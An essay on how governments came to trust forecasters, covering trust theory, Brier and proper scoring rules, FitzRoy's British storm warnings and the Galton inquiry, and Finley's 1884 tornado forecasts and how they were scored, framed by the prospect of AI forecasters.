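# How governments came to trust technical forecasters, and what AI advisors would need

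## What it means for a government to rely on a forecaster

Governments act every day on forecasts that they cannot check in advance. A port authority keeps ships in harbour because a weather service expects a gale. A legislature rewrites a bill because its budget office expects the first version to cost too much, and a central bank raises interest rates because its economists expect inflation to climb. Officials have to decide before anyone knows the outcome. They need forecasters because they usually lack the training to make the forecasts themselves, and for the same reason they usually cannot follow the forecaster's reasoning in detail.

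So the official ends up judging the forecaster rather than the forecast. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill explained why this is hard. People in daily life judge each other through repeated dealings, but in public life they deal with strangers, institutions they cannot see into and "arcane" expertise. They therefore have to find or construct indirect ways of judging honesty, reliability, competence and motivation.

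Officials may soon face the same difficulty with AI. At a conference in June 2026, Philip Tetlock, a professor who has studied forecasters for decades, said that AI may soon come very close to the best human forecasters or pass them (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Even if an AI system had an excellent record, officials would still wonder whether it was honest and what motivated it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and deference

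As a first approximation, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* defines trust as an attitude, or a mixture of attitudes such as hope and belief, that leaves the person who holds it vulnerable to someone else. The vulnerability matters because people who have guarantees or proofs don't need to trust, as O'Neill (2002) put it in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, but an official waiting on next week's weather has neither.

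A forecaster's trustworthiness doesn't depend on whether people trust it. O'Neill's *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* reduces trustworthiness to whether someone is competent in the relevant matter, honest, and reliable. People can misjudge this in either direction. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their savings, while some British and German parents mistrusted the measles vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Opinion polls therefore give an official little help in judging a forecaster. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but these figures measure the respondents' attitudes rather than the trustworthiness of either profession. Since other people decide whether to trust a forecaster, the forecaster can only give them evidence that it is trustworthy.

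That evidence has to be hard to fake, because an untrustworthy adviser has good reason to appear trustworthy. A dated prediction that anyone can later compare with the event is much harder to fake than a confident manner, which any adviser can adopt.

Deference is the practice of acting on a forecaster's judgement without redoing the analysis. A law or rule often requires it. The historian Theodore Porter describes a clear case in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Under the American Flood Control Act of 1936, the government could authorise a flood-control project only after the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's dams and levees, had found that the project's benefits would exceed its costs. Those benefits lay in the future, so the finding was partly a forecast. A member of Congress who thought the Corps's arithmetic was worthless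 still needed its finding to get a dam authorised.

When a binding rule requires a government to use a forecast, its deference is weak evidence of trust. O'Neill points out that people who mistrust their tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, so drinking it is some evidence of trust. But nobody can opt out of public goods or public harms, and she argues that where people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Governments also sometimes believe their forecaster but override the forecast for political reasons. A binding rule stops officials from choosing whichever forecast is most convenient, but it also binds them when the forecaster is wrong.

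### Four conditions for comparing forecasters

Much of the indirect evidence an official can get about a forecaster comes from four conditions: a track record, independence, transparency, and decent conduct after failure. A forecaster can meet some and fail others, which makes the conditions useful for comparing, say, a weather service with a budget office.

A track record is a published set of past forecasts compared with what happened. It helps show whether a forecaster is competent and reliable, but only if the forecasts are definite enough to turn out wrong. Many experts avoid making such forecasts. In the Harvard Kennedy School account, Tetlock gives the example of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He added that high-status forecasters have little reason to give numbers, since the best they can do is tie with less eminent rivals. If he is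 right, the most prominent advisers will seldom track their accuracy voluntarily, and someone else will have to make them do it.

A forecaster is independent when its staff, budget and methods are protected from people who gain or lose by the forecast. Without that protection, an economist who knows that a tax cut will lose money may still understate the loss because the minister proposing the cut could fire them. But independence does not make a forecaster more competent, and a fully protected one can still be badly wrong for years.

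O'Neill is sceptical of transparency because it removes secrecy but may do little to prevent deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth or write something bland. Even a thousand pages of model documentation can leave a minister no better informed. She asks instead for information that readers can trace to a source and check, together with "substantive and knowledgeable independent judgement" of the work. For forecasts, the practical test is probably whether a competent outsider could reproduce the number and find any mistakes in it, which a minister can't do but can watch others attempt.

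Conduct after failure is what the forecaster does once everyone can see that a forecast was wrong. It may publish the error, explain it and change its methods, or it may reinterpret the original forecast so that it no longer looks wrong. O'Neill trusts a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to her. A forecasting office that publishes its own errors does something similar, since critics can use them against it. A new forecaster can't offer this kind of evidence until one of its forecasts has failed.

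### Why officials turn to explicit rules

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives the best-known explanation of why officials tie their decisions to a calculation. Porter argues that they do it when they are weak, and that insistence on impersonal rules is a response to distrust. Exposed officials, whose judgement looks to outsiders like favouritism, protect themselves by following a rule that leaves them little visible discretion, while secure elites exercise judgement and expect others to accept it. He rejects the common views that government offices adopt quantitative methods to imitate physics or because experts have seized power.

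In one of Porter's cases, leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement. They lost to regulators, who feared for investors' confidence and pressed for standard categories. The profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. *In Numbers We Trust*, a 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that accountants and actuaries in Victorian Britain, by contrast, deflected government attempts to impose standard methods on insurance firms, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public.

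The Army Corps of Engineers is the more instructive case, because its calculations concerned the future. For years it answered to friendly congressional committees whose members wanted projects for their own districts and did not look hard at the figures. Then electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings, who made the Corps explain its sampling, its estimates of freight traffic and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these fights but made the agency's discretion very hard to defend.

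A rival agency did the Corps more damage. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide the matter, but each agency had its own method of measuring benefits, and the methods gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another such quarrel, the government later adopted uniform methods and brought in academic economists to apply them. Porter calls the resulting authority a "power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Economists could work close to the decision because everyone assumed that they were only following the rules.

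If Porter is right, a government may start deferring to a forecast because of its own political troubles, when nobody has shown that the forecast is any good.

The historian William Deringer's *Calculated Values* (2018) supports a serious objection, that officials protecting themselves were not the original users of political arithmetic. *Book chronicles the birth of statistical arguments in public debate* (Dizikes, 2018) summarises Deringer's finding that numerical argument became a regular part of British politics between 1688 and about 1720, when Parliament had gained control of state finance and two parties were fighting in a growing press. Partisans used numbers to attack their opponents, and outsiders relied on them heavily. Archibald Hutcheson, a critic of the South Sea Company, calculated that its shares were overpriced, and the crash of 1720 supported his conclusion. The historian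 John Handel uses the point against Porter, arguing that the authority of numbers has been fragile for most of its history and that the trusted official statistic is more of an exception than an endpoint.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Porter. Handel portrays Porter's experts as using numbers to assert power over the public, whereas Porter stresses how little power they had, and the railway men at the Corps's hearings behaved much like Deringer's pamphleteers. But it is still a difficulty for Porter that when both sides can calculate, a calculation need not settle the dispute. Deringer himself notes that changing a couple of assumptions can produce a very different conclusion, and the Kings River dispute had two official sets of numbers. Porter's thesis explains well why an official would adopt a rule, but less well why opponents would accept the result.

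A dispute over tomorrow's rain forecast can be settled by tomorrow night. The Kings River engineers had no comparable way to settle theirs, because an estimate of a dam's benefits can stay in dispute for decades.

### Scoring a forecaster

Comparing forecasts with events still requires an agreed method. Weather services call this comparison verification, and they argued about how to do it for more than half a century. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau identified a central problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Under a badly designed score, a forecaster can do well by "hedging" or "playing the system", and may find it easier to study the scoring formula than the weather.

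His remedy, now called the Brier score, applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take the gap between the two, square it, and average the squares over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and lower is better. (Brier's original version also added in the squared gap for "no rain", so his figures are exactly double the modern ones.)

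Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and a lazy forecaster says "30%" every morning. On the wet days the gap is 0.7, and on the dry days it is 0.3, so the score is

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

Anyone with an almanac can score 0.21. Skill is a forecaster's accuracy beyond that of such a simple rule. It is usually measured by dividing the forecaster's score by the rule's score and subtracting the result from 1. A forecaster who scores 0.15 has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29, and has removed 29% of the almanac's error. Zero means no improvement on the almanac, and a negative figure means the almanac was better. This comparison is necessary because raw scores mislead. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a forecaster who always says "1%" gets an excellent score of about 0.01 without using any meteorology.

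Calibration is separate from skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The lazy forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, but has no skill. Useful forecasts must also separate the wet days from the dry ones, which forecasters call resolution. Brier tabulated 85 real rain forecasts that had some resolution but were poorly calibrated. Rain was more frequent when the forecasters gave it a higher probability, but when they put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Nobody could have known without the table that these probabilities needed adjusting.

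The Brier score also deals with the forecaster who plays the system. Let p be the chance of rain that the forecaster really believes in, and q the chance that the forecaster announces. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the announcement. The second term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by announcing their true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition that a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well.

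Plausible alternatives fail this test. Suppose the weather service averages the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% then expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for saying "no chance". Under that rule, an honest forecaster would learn to stop mentioning the risk of rain.

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts assumes that announcing a forecast does not change the event. That is a safe assumption for rain but not for a bank run, which a forecast can help cause. The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares about the score. A forecaster who cares more about pleasing a minister may accept a slightly worse average score, so forecasters need to be independent even when the scoring rule is good.

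### Why a good average may not help with a rare decision

Governments most need advice on rare events, such as catastrophic floods or banking collapses, but even an excellent record can provide little evidence of how well a forecaster predicts them.

One reason is that a single bad forecast barely changes an average score. Suppose the forecaster who averages 0.15 gives a 1% chance of rain on the morning of a ruinous cloudburst. The penalty for that day is 0.98, close to the maximum, but over a thousand forecasts it moves the average only from 0.150 to about 0.151, which someone reading the annual report would not notice. The Brier score weights every day equally, but the official cares more about that one day than about the other 999 combined. Brier acknowledged a version of this problem in 1950, when he reported the long-standing complaint that the forecasts with the best scores may not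 be the most useful.

Rare events are hard to score separately because there are so few cases. One agency might put the yearly chance of a disastrous flood at 1% and a rival might put it at 5%, a difference that could determine whether a barrier is built. Suppose 20 years then pass without a flood. The probability of that outcome was about 82% under the first agency's estimate and about 36% under the rival's, so two decades of evidence favour the first agency by little more than two to one. A single flood during those years would have favoured the rival by about the same margin.

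The rare decision may also be a different kind of task. O'Neill remarks that she might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and no number of correctly treated sore throats would change that. Similarly, an economic model's close tracking of ordinary years is evidence only that it works in ordinary years. The relationships it relies on may break down in a crisis, and officials could not tell this from its past scores. An official who has to act anyway must rely more on the other evidence: whether the forecaster had anything to gain from the answer, whether outside experts have been able to challenge the method, and what the forecaster did the last time it was badly wrong.

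## British storm warnings, 1859 to 1879

On the night of 25 October 1859 a storm wrecked the steam clipper *Royal Charter* on the coast of Anglesey, in north Wales, near the end of a two-month voyage from Melbourne to Liverpool. About 459 people died. *The Royal Charter Gale*, from the archive of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, puts the storm's full toll at 800 lives and 133 ships.

Robert FitzRoy was convinced that a warning could have prevented the disaster. He had commanded HMS *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage around the world, and since 1854 he had headed the small Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, the ministry that dealt with merchant shipping. His job was to collect weather records from ships so that captains could choose faster and safer routes. After the wreck he reconstructed the storm's path to show that someone could have tracked it, and he argued that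 a telegram could reach the ports ahead of a gale. The British Association, a society of scientists, pressed the same case on the government, according to James Burton's *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (1989). The Board of Trade gave its approval in June 1860.

### How a warning reached a harbour

Within three months FitzRoy had instruments at 13 coastal stations. His observers were telegraph clerks with printed instructions and no training, because he thought prompt reports mattered more than knowledge of meteorology. The clerks noted the pressure, temperature, wind and state of the sea, and wired the readings to London in a short code. FitzRoy also received reports from the French coast in exchange for British ones.

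If FitzRoy expected a gale, he sent a telegram with a list of places and a phrase such as "South Cone". The clerk at each place hoisted the signal on a mast, and coastguards repeated it along the shore. A cone pointing up meant a gale from the north, and one pointing down meant a gale from the south. A drum meant gales from several directions in succession, and a drum with a cone meant a heavy gale. The shapes looked the same from every side, so ships' crews could read them from any position. A customs record on the transcription site FromThePage shows that at 2 pm on 13 September 1861 FitzRoy told the clerk at Hull to hoist the cone point downwards, and that officials then asked the customs house to report on a special form what weather had followed.

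Burton dates FitzRoy's first warnings to 6 February 1861. A fleet at Shields, on the Tyne, ignored them and sailed. The storm wrecked many of its ships, and sailors paid more attention to the warnings after that.

FitzRoy based his storm signals on a theory, which he explained in *Forecasts of Weather* to readers of the lifeboat service's journal. He believed that two great currents of air, a cold one from the north and a warm one from the south, were always pushing past each other over Britain, and that storms were eddies between them. He also thought the whole mass of air drifted east, so a forecaster in London who knew the conditions for about 500 miles around could work out what would arrive over the next two days. To make a forecast, he compared the changes in pressure, wind and temperature from station to station, without drawing a weather map, and relied heavily on experience. He issued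 his conclusions within an hour.

FitzRoy was already making these judgements, so he decided to publish them. *The Times* printed the first daily forecast on 1 August 1861. According to the Met Office, he had permission to issue storm warnings but not daily forecasts. Each forecast gave the expected wind for a region and a word or two such as "fine". "Forecast" was his own term, and he insisted that a forecast was a weaker claim than a "prophecy". The public loved the forecasts. Peter Moore reports in *The birth of the weather forecast* that racegoers used them to choose their clothes and place their bets, and that Queen Victoria once sent messengers to FitzRoy's house to ask about the weather for her crossing to the Isle of Wight.

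### Who objected, and why

Many men of science thought FitzRoy was wrong to predict the weather before anyone had found its laws. According to Sarah Dry's *Fishermen and Forecasts* (2007), the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, had advised the government in 1855 that the new department should gather statistics from which those laws would eventually emerge. The philosopher William Whewell had described such a sequence, in which observers patiently collected data for a long time before a Newton could find the laws.

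Official forecasts also caused embarrassment, because sellers of astrological almanacs had long made money from weather prophecy. In *The Man With The Weather Eye*, Victoria Carroll describes the worry that an official forecast in a newspaper would blur the difference between the almanac sellers and real scientists. But scientific opinion was divided. The astronomer John Herschel had backed storm warnings from the start, and in 1863 the Royal Society expressed confidence in FitzRoy.

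Newspapers made fun of FitzRoy's failed forecasts. In April 1862 several mocked him for not predicting heavy rain. The *Cork Examiner* made the more serious complaint that a gale warning had reached the port twelve hours after the gale ended.

FitzRoy blamed some of the hostility on shipowners, who lost revenue when their captains stayed in port, but this is his own account of his enemies and calls for some caution. He hinted at a similar motive in Augustus Smith, the MP who attacked him most persistently. Smith held the lease of the Isles of Scilly, and FitzRoy remarked that fewer ships in distress had put into the harbours there since the warnings began, which meant fewer harbour dues. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Smith told the Commons in July 1864 that he had gone through the forecasts and found them "twice wrong to once right". He did not explain how he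 had counted, though his interest in the dues would not make the tally false.

Lord Clarence Paget, who answered him, said that people all along the coast paid great attention to the signals. He added that a naval officer who sailed in spite of one and damaged his ship would probably be blamed, unless he had strict orders not to delay. Merchant captains were freer to ignore the signals, and waiting cost money, so their willingness to wait is fairly good evidence that they trusted the warnings. It is weaker evidence that the warnings were accurate. In *Remarks on the Gales of October and November, 1863*, FitzRoy admitted that he could not say what good his warnings had done, because the ships that would otherwise have sailed "tell no tale".

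### The Galton inquiry

FitzRoy was by then overworked, short of money and prone to depression. He killed himself on 30 April 1865. The Board of Trade soon proposed an inquiry into his department. An extract from Malcolm Walker's history in the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015) lists the inquiry's three members. The Royal Society nominated Francis Galton, who mapped weather himself and considered FitzRoy's forecasting unscientific. The Board of Trade chose one of its own secretaries, T. H. Farrer, and the Admiralty chose Frederick Evans, a naval officer from its chart-making office. Nobody from the Meteorological Department was a member, though the three men consulted Thomas Babington, FitzRoy's deputy and temporary successor.

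In April 1866 they reported "no evidence" that the daily forecasts were useful and wanted them stopped at once. They called the storm warnings "highly prized" and to some degree successful, and recommended continuing them while someone worked out and tested the principles behind them. Their main complaint was that Babington could not state the method as rules that another person could learn. This was a reasonable worry, since a government that relies on one man's skill loses it when he dies. Yet Babington had been doing most of the forecasting since late 1864, and the results for that year were about average, so FitzRoy had evidently taught at least one person.

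Those results come from figures in the committee's report. Colonel William Sykes, an MP and amateur meteorologist, read them to the Commons in July 1867 in defence of the warnings, as Hansard's *storm warnings resolution* records:

| Year | Warnings | Followed by a gale | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862–63 | 160 | 81% | not quoted |
| 1863–64 | 125 | 68% | 52% |
| 1864–65 | 129 | 75% | 33.6% |
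| All three years | 414 | 75% | 38% |

A warning counted as a success if a gale followed within two or three days. Reports of the weather came from observers, mainly coastguards, whom the Board's Wreck Department had asked to keep watch for 72 hours after each signal.

The report's appendices also scored the warnings station by station. The north-east coast of England had nine observers. If FitzRoy warned that coast and only one observer recorded a gale, Galton counted one success and eight failures, or 11%. Burton's test, which follows modern practice, treats the coast as a single sea area and would count the same warning as correct. When he rescored the warnings for December 1863 this way, the success rate rose from 61% to 90%. For three other days that year, which he picked largely at random, it rose from 44% to 76%. He adds that the observers stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker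 than at sea.

FitzRoy had objected to counting station by station in a draft of his 1862 report. Galton rejected the objection in 1866, arguing that if a forecaster warns a whole district, a gale ought to reach most of it. That standard suits a fisherman at Whitby, who wants to know about Whitby, but a collier sailing down the coast has to worry about a gale anywhere along it, so Burton's count is probably closer to what most ships needed. It is also generous, because in December a gale somewhere on a long coast within three days is likely anyway. Even 90% does not establish skill, since neither count includes a comparison with a simple rule such as hoisting the drum every day in winter.

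Both counts also covered only the warnings that FitzRoy issued. A forecaster could score perfectly by warning only when certain, even if many gales arrived without warning. FitzRoy conceded that official scrutiny of his results had pushed him toward such caution, because it had "somewhat discouraged" him from hoisting signals quickly. Meteorologists did not begin to develop formal measures that also count missed storms until the 1880s.

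Galton's other argument was worse. He listed the maxims he supposed the department used, and imagined a forecast that relied on three of them, each correct 80% of the time. Its chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so a forecaster would do worse the more maxims he used. This assumes that a forecast fails if any one of its maxims is wrong. Burton objects that several indications together might raise the chance of success. A falling barometer and a change of wind, for example, can both be signs of the same gale. Suppose that a gale is as likely as not, and that three signs each independently point the right way 80% of the time. When all three point to a gale, its probability is 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%. Real signs overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but agreement between them should still make a forecaster more confident.

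### How the warnings stopped and came back

The last daily forecast appeared on 28 May 1866. FitzRoy had started the forecasts without authority, and they had few defenders in Parliament. Even Sykes agreed with the committee that they should end.

The storm warnings stopped even though the inquiry had recommended keeping them. The Royal Society agreed to appoint a committee of unpaid scientists to run the department, on what became a grant of £10,000 a year. But it would not take on the warnings, which it described as "founded on rules mainly empirical", and left the government to arrange them if it wanted them. The Treasury would not pay without a very strong case that the warnings were useful, and the Board of Trade was handing its weather work over to the scientists. So the Board gave eight days' notice and suspended the warnings on 7 December 1866. Babington resigned the same day. None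 of these bodies had shown that the warnings failed, and each had left the decision to the others.

The ports protested at once. Sykes counted 28 petitions to the Commons with 1,744 signatures, and called the scientists' refusal "scientific pedantry". Joseph Baxendell, of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, made the best argument. He pointed out that engineers used rules about the strength of metals, and navigators corrected their compasses in iron ships, without a full theory of either. He said that a science that aims at prediction improves by continually comparing its predictions with what happens. If he was right, stopping the warnings also cut off a source of the evidence the scientists said they were waiting for.

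The new committee offered to telegraph weather observations to any port that would pay half the cost. A minister explained to the Commons in July 1867 that the committee would tell Aberdeen that a gale was blowing at Penzance, but not whether to expect one at Aberdeen. By then a large deputation that included MPs had called on the President of the Board of Trade, and the committee had learned that it would lose its grant unless it added storm warnings to its duties. It gave way by stages, and the service formally resumed on 30 November 1867. The first signals went up in January 1868.

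Officially, the signals were no longer predictions. A notice stated that the drum "does not imply any prophecy of wind or weather" and meant only that there was a disturbance somewhere which might arrive. When Sykes asked in 1870 how many of the latest 55 signals had been followed by storms, a minister replied, according to Hansard, that he had misunderstood their meaning. Yet to decide which ports to notify, someone in London still had to guess where the storm was going. The committee was therefore still making forecasts, but it refused to let anyone check their accuracy. It restored FitzRoy's system in all essentials only in March 1874.

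The warnings had returned because users pressed for them. Nobody had settled how accurate they were, or even how to measure their accuracy, and the scientists in charge still disliked them. It is also uncertain whether the gap in warnings in 1867 led to more deaths. Burton thinks the figures for deaths in British waters are consistent with such an effect, but he concedes that the sample is very small, and one year's deaths depend heavily on that year's storms.

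### Why the public waited until 1879

Nobody threatened the committee's grant over the daily forecasts, since their readers mostly risked getting wet. The forecasts returned only after the scientists changed their minds. By the mid-1870s the office was publishing daily weather charts, the United States had its own forecasting service, and an international congress in Vienna in 1873 had strongly supported prediction. Galton himself initiated the return of full public forecasts, which began on 1 April 1879. The charts gave the forecasts a more respectable basis, but the methods had changed less than the scientists' attitude. Robert Scott, who ran the office, wrote in 1887 that its forecasting principles were mainly FitzRoy's.

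The scoring had become more lenient. The office called a daily forecast successful if more than half of it was right, and by that test its success rate rose from 75% in 1879 to 83% in 1885. The share that was completely right rose from 28% to 51%. The office also reported that 80% of its storm warnings over roughly the same years had succeeded. The time limit was now 48 hours instead of 72, which made the test harder, but a warning passed if a wind of force 6, well below gale force, blew anywhere along the coast it covered. If the office had required a gale, the figure would have been 57%. Galton sat on the council that oversaw this work, and Burton found no sign that anyone at the time remarked on how differently Galton had scored FitzRoy.

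## American tornado forecasts and the problem of scoring rare events

In 1884, a quarrel in the United States over John Finley's tornado forecasts led to the first formal measures of forecast accuracy that counted missed storms. The scoring of FitzRoy's warnings had left these out. Finley was a sergeant in the Army Signal Corps, which ran the national weather service until the civilian Weather Bureau took over in 1890.

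Finley had studied tornadoes since 1878 and had worked out which weather patterns tended to come before them. In *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*, Geelhart lists 15 signs that Finley looked for, including a well-defined low-pressure area, sharp temperature contrasts and rising humidity southeast of the low.

From March to May 1884 he tried these ideas out on 18 districts in the central and eastern states. Twice a day he stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He counted a "favourable" forecast as correct if someone reported a funnel-shaped cloud inside the district during that time, and an "unfavourable" one as correct if nobody did. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

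| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of forecasts that were correct. Over the three months this was (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803, or 96.6%.

### Gilbert's and Peirce's replies

Two months later Grove Karl Gilbert, a government geologist, pointed out that a forecaster could have beaten Finley by saying "no tornado" every time. That forecaster would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%, and made 51 mistakes to Finley's 95. In a passage that Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*, Gilbert praised Finley's progress and said the fallacy was to treat forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult.

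Gilbert began his own measure by throwing out the 2,680 easy successes. That left 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or someone saw one, or both. He had 28 hits among them, a ratio of 0.228. But some of those hits could have been luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so a person who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random should expect 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from both parts of the fraction and called the result the ratio of success:

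(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

The logician and philosopher Charles Peirce answered in the journal *Science* with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He imagined a forecaster who knows the answer for certain on some fraction of occasions and guesses blindly on the rest. The forecaster's score is the fraction known. Call it i, and let g be the chance that a blind guess is "tornado". This forecaster gives warning of a fraction i + (1 − i)g of all tornadoes, and raises a false alarm on a fraction (1 − i)g of the occasions without one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves i. Peirce's measure is therefore the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast) minus the false alarm rate (the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one):

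28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Both men gave the lazy forecaster zero, but Peirce's score for Finley was more than twice Gilbert's. The gap comes from the false alarms. Peirce divided the 72 false alarms by 2,752 quiet occasions, which makes them almost disappear. Gilbert set them beside the 28 hits and 23 misses, where they dominate. Suppose that Finley had raised twice as many false alarms and caught no more tornadoes:

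| Measure | Always "no tornado" | Finley | Finley with 144 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 98.2% | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Gilbert | 0 | 0.216 | 0.130 |
| Peirce | 0 | 0.523 | 0.497 |

Gilbert's score drops by 40% and Peirce's by 5%. If Finley had caught one more tornado but issued 53 more false alarms, his Peirce score would still have risen. His Gilbert score would have risen with four more false alarms for that extra tornado, but not with five. A forecaster judged by Peirce's score therefore has good reason to warn freely, while one judged by Gilbert's has to be more selective. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, notes that for rare events Peirce's score is close to the hit rate alone.

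Both men's exchange rates follow from the arithmetic, not from the actual losses that tornadoes and false alarms cause. Peirce's rate would change if tornadoes became more common.

### Whether Finley could forecast tornadoes

Finley's headline figure was misleading, but his forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his forecasts of a tornado and only 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. He had 28 hits, and random guessing would have produced about two.

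It is easy to do better than blind guessing, though. Finley knew from past records which districts and months had the most tornadoes, and Halbert suspects that his results were no better than a forecast made from those records alone. Nobody seems to have done that calculation for 1884, but a rough check suggests he did better. Each district received about 156 forecasts. Even if all 51 tornado occasions had fallen in two districts, someone who always forecast tornadoes for those two would have been right 16% of the time. Knowing the likeliest hours would have helped too, so this check isn't conclusive, but Finley's 28% would have been hard to reach without reading the maps.

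For the eight-hour periods in May, Finley beat even the lazy forecaster on percentage correct. He forecast ten tornadoes, eight of which appeared, and missed six others, so he made 8 mistakes against the lazy forecaster's 14. (Gilbert wrote that the lazy forecaster would have won in every period, but by the figures in Murphy's table this one is an exception.) Ten forecasts are very few, however, and Finley did worse the following year. In June 1885 he had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, according to Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887).

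H. Allen Hazen took up the question, apparently at Finley's request, and thought Gilbert's method unfair. If a tornado touched down five miles outside the district Finley named, Gilbert counted two errors, a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. Hazen gave partial credit for near misses instead, and the score for June rose from 15% to 49%. His complaint about boundaries was fair, and it resembles Burton's complaint about Galton's scoring of the British coast. But Hazen also gave some credit for destructive storms that were not tornadoes, and he chose his weights when he already knew the results of the forecasts, which would let a sympathetic scorer raise any forecaster's score.

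### Why the Signal Corps barred the word

The Signal Corps ended the forecasts mainly because it feared their effect on the public, though the public had seen little of them. The St. Paul Daily Globe's *Predicting Tornadoes* reported in October 1885 that the daily bulletins used the forecasts only when the signs were strong, and then with the wording "severe local storms".

The Corps then banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts. *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999) says the ban kept Finley's predictions from the public after 1886, while the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* dates the order to 1887. The chief signal officer's report for 1887 explained that the harm done by a tornado prediction "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself". The National Weather Service attributes this judgement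 to General William Hazen, while Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados* attributes it to his successor, Adolphus Greely. Atlas Obscura also mentions a commercial motive, as businessmen had complained that Finley was making their region look dangerous to investors.

The worry about alarm had some basis. Seventy-two of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts had been wrong, and his districts were so large that even a correct forecast would have frightened many people who never saw a tornado. But officials do not seem to have measured the harm. In 1899 the head of the Weather Bureau's Oklahoma section claimed, almost certainly without counting the deaths, that damp storm shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes that had ever occurred.

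The Weather Bureau inherited the ban, and its station regulations of 1905, 1915 and 1934 all prohibited tornado forecasts. Record-keeping also suffered. According to WhyDoMath, a mathematics education site, the official weather history of Kansas lists no tornadoes between 1897 and 1913. Without records of when tornadoes occurred, nobody could improve on Finley's rules or score new ones.

### Tinker Air Force Base and the return of the forecasts

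On the evening of 20 March 1948, a tornado crossed Tinker Air Force Base, near Oklahoma City, and did more than $10 million of damage. Investigators decided that it "was not forecastable given the present state of the art", according to Physics Today's *First tornado forecast* (2016). General Fred Borum nevertheless told two weather officers, Major Ernest Fawbush and Captain Robert Miller, to find out whether they could forecast such storms. They studied charts from earlier outbreaks, and on the morning of 25 March they saw much the same pattern.

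Miller later admitted that they had tried to avoid committing themselves. Tinker Air Force Base's *Tinker Airmen first to predict tornadoes* quotes his recollection that they told Borum the chance of a second tornado striking the same area within 20 years was infinitesimal, and that nobody had ever issued an operational tornado forecast. Borum replied that they were about to set a precedent. They issued the forecast at 2:50 pm, according to Fox 26 Houston's *America's first-ever tornado forecast issued 75 years ago* (2023). Crews moved aircraft into hangars and controllers left the tower. A tornado hit the base shortly after six and caused another $6 million of damage, but injured nobody.

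Popular accounts often call this the first tornado forecast in America, but Finley had already made a hundred. It was also a single success, and Corfidi calls the second tornado "fortuitous". The base later counted 67 of 75 forecasts (89%) by the Fawbush and Miller method as verified. This is far better than Finley's 28%, but the count leaves out tornadoes that struck without a forecast. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how large an area each forecast covered.

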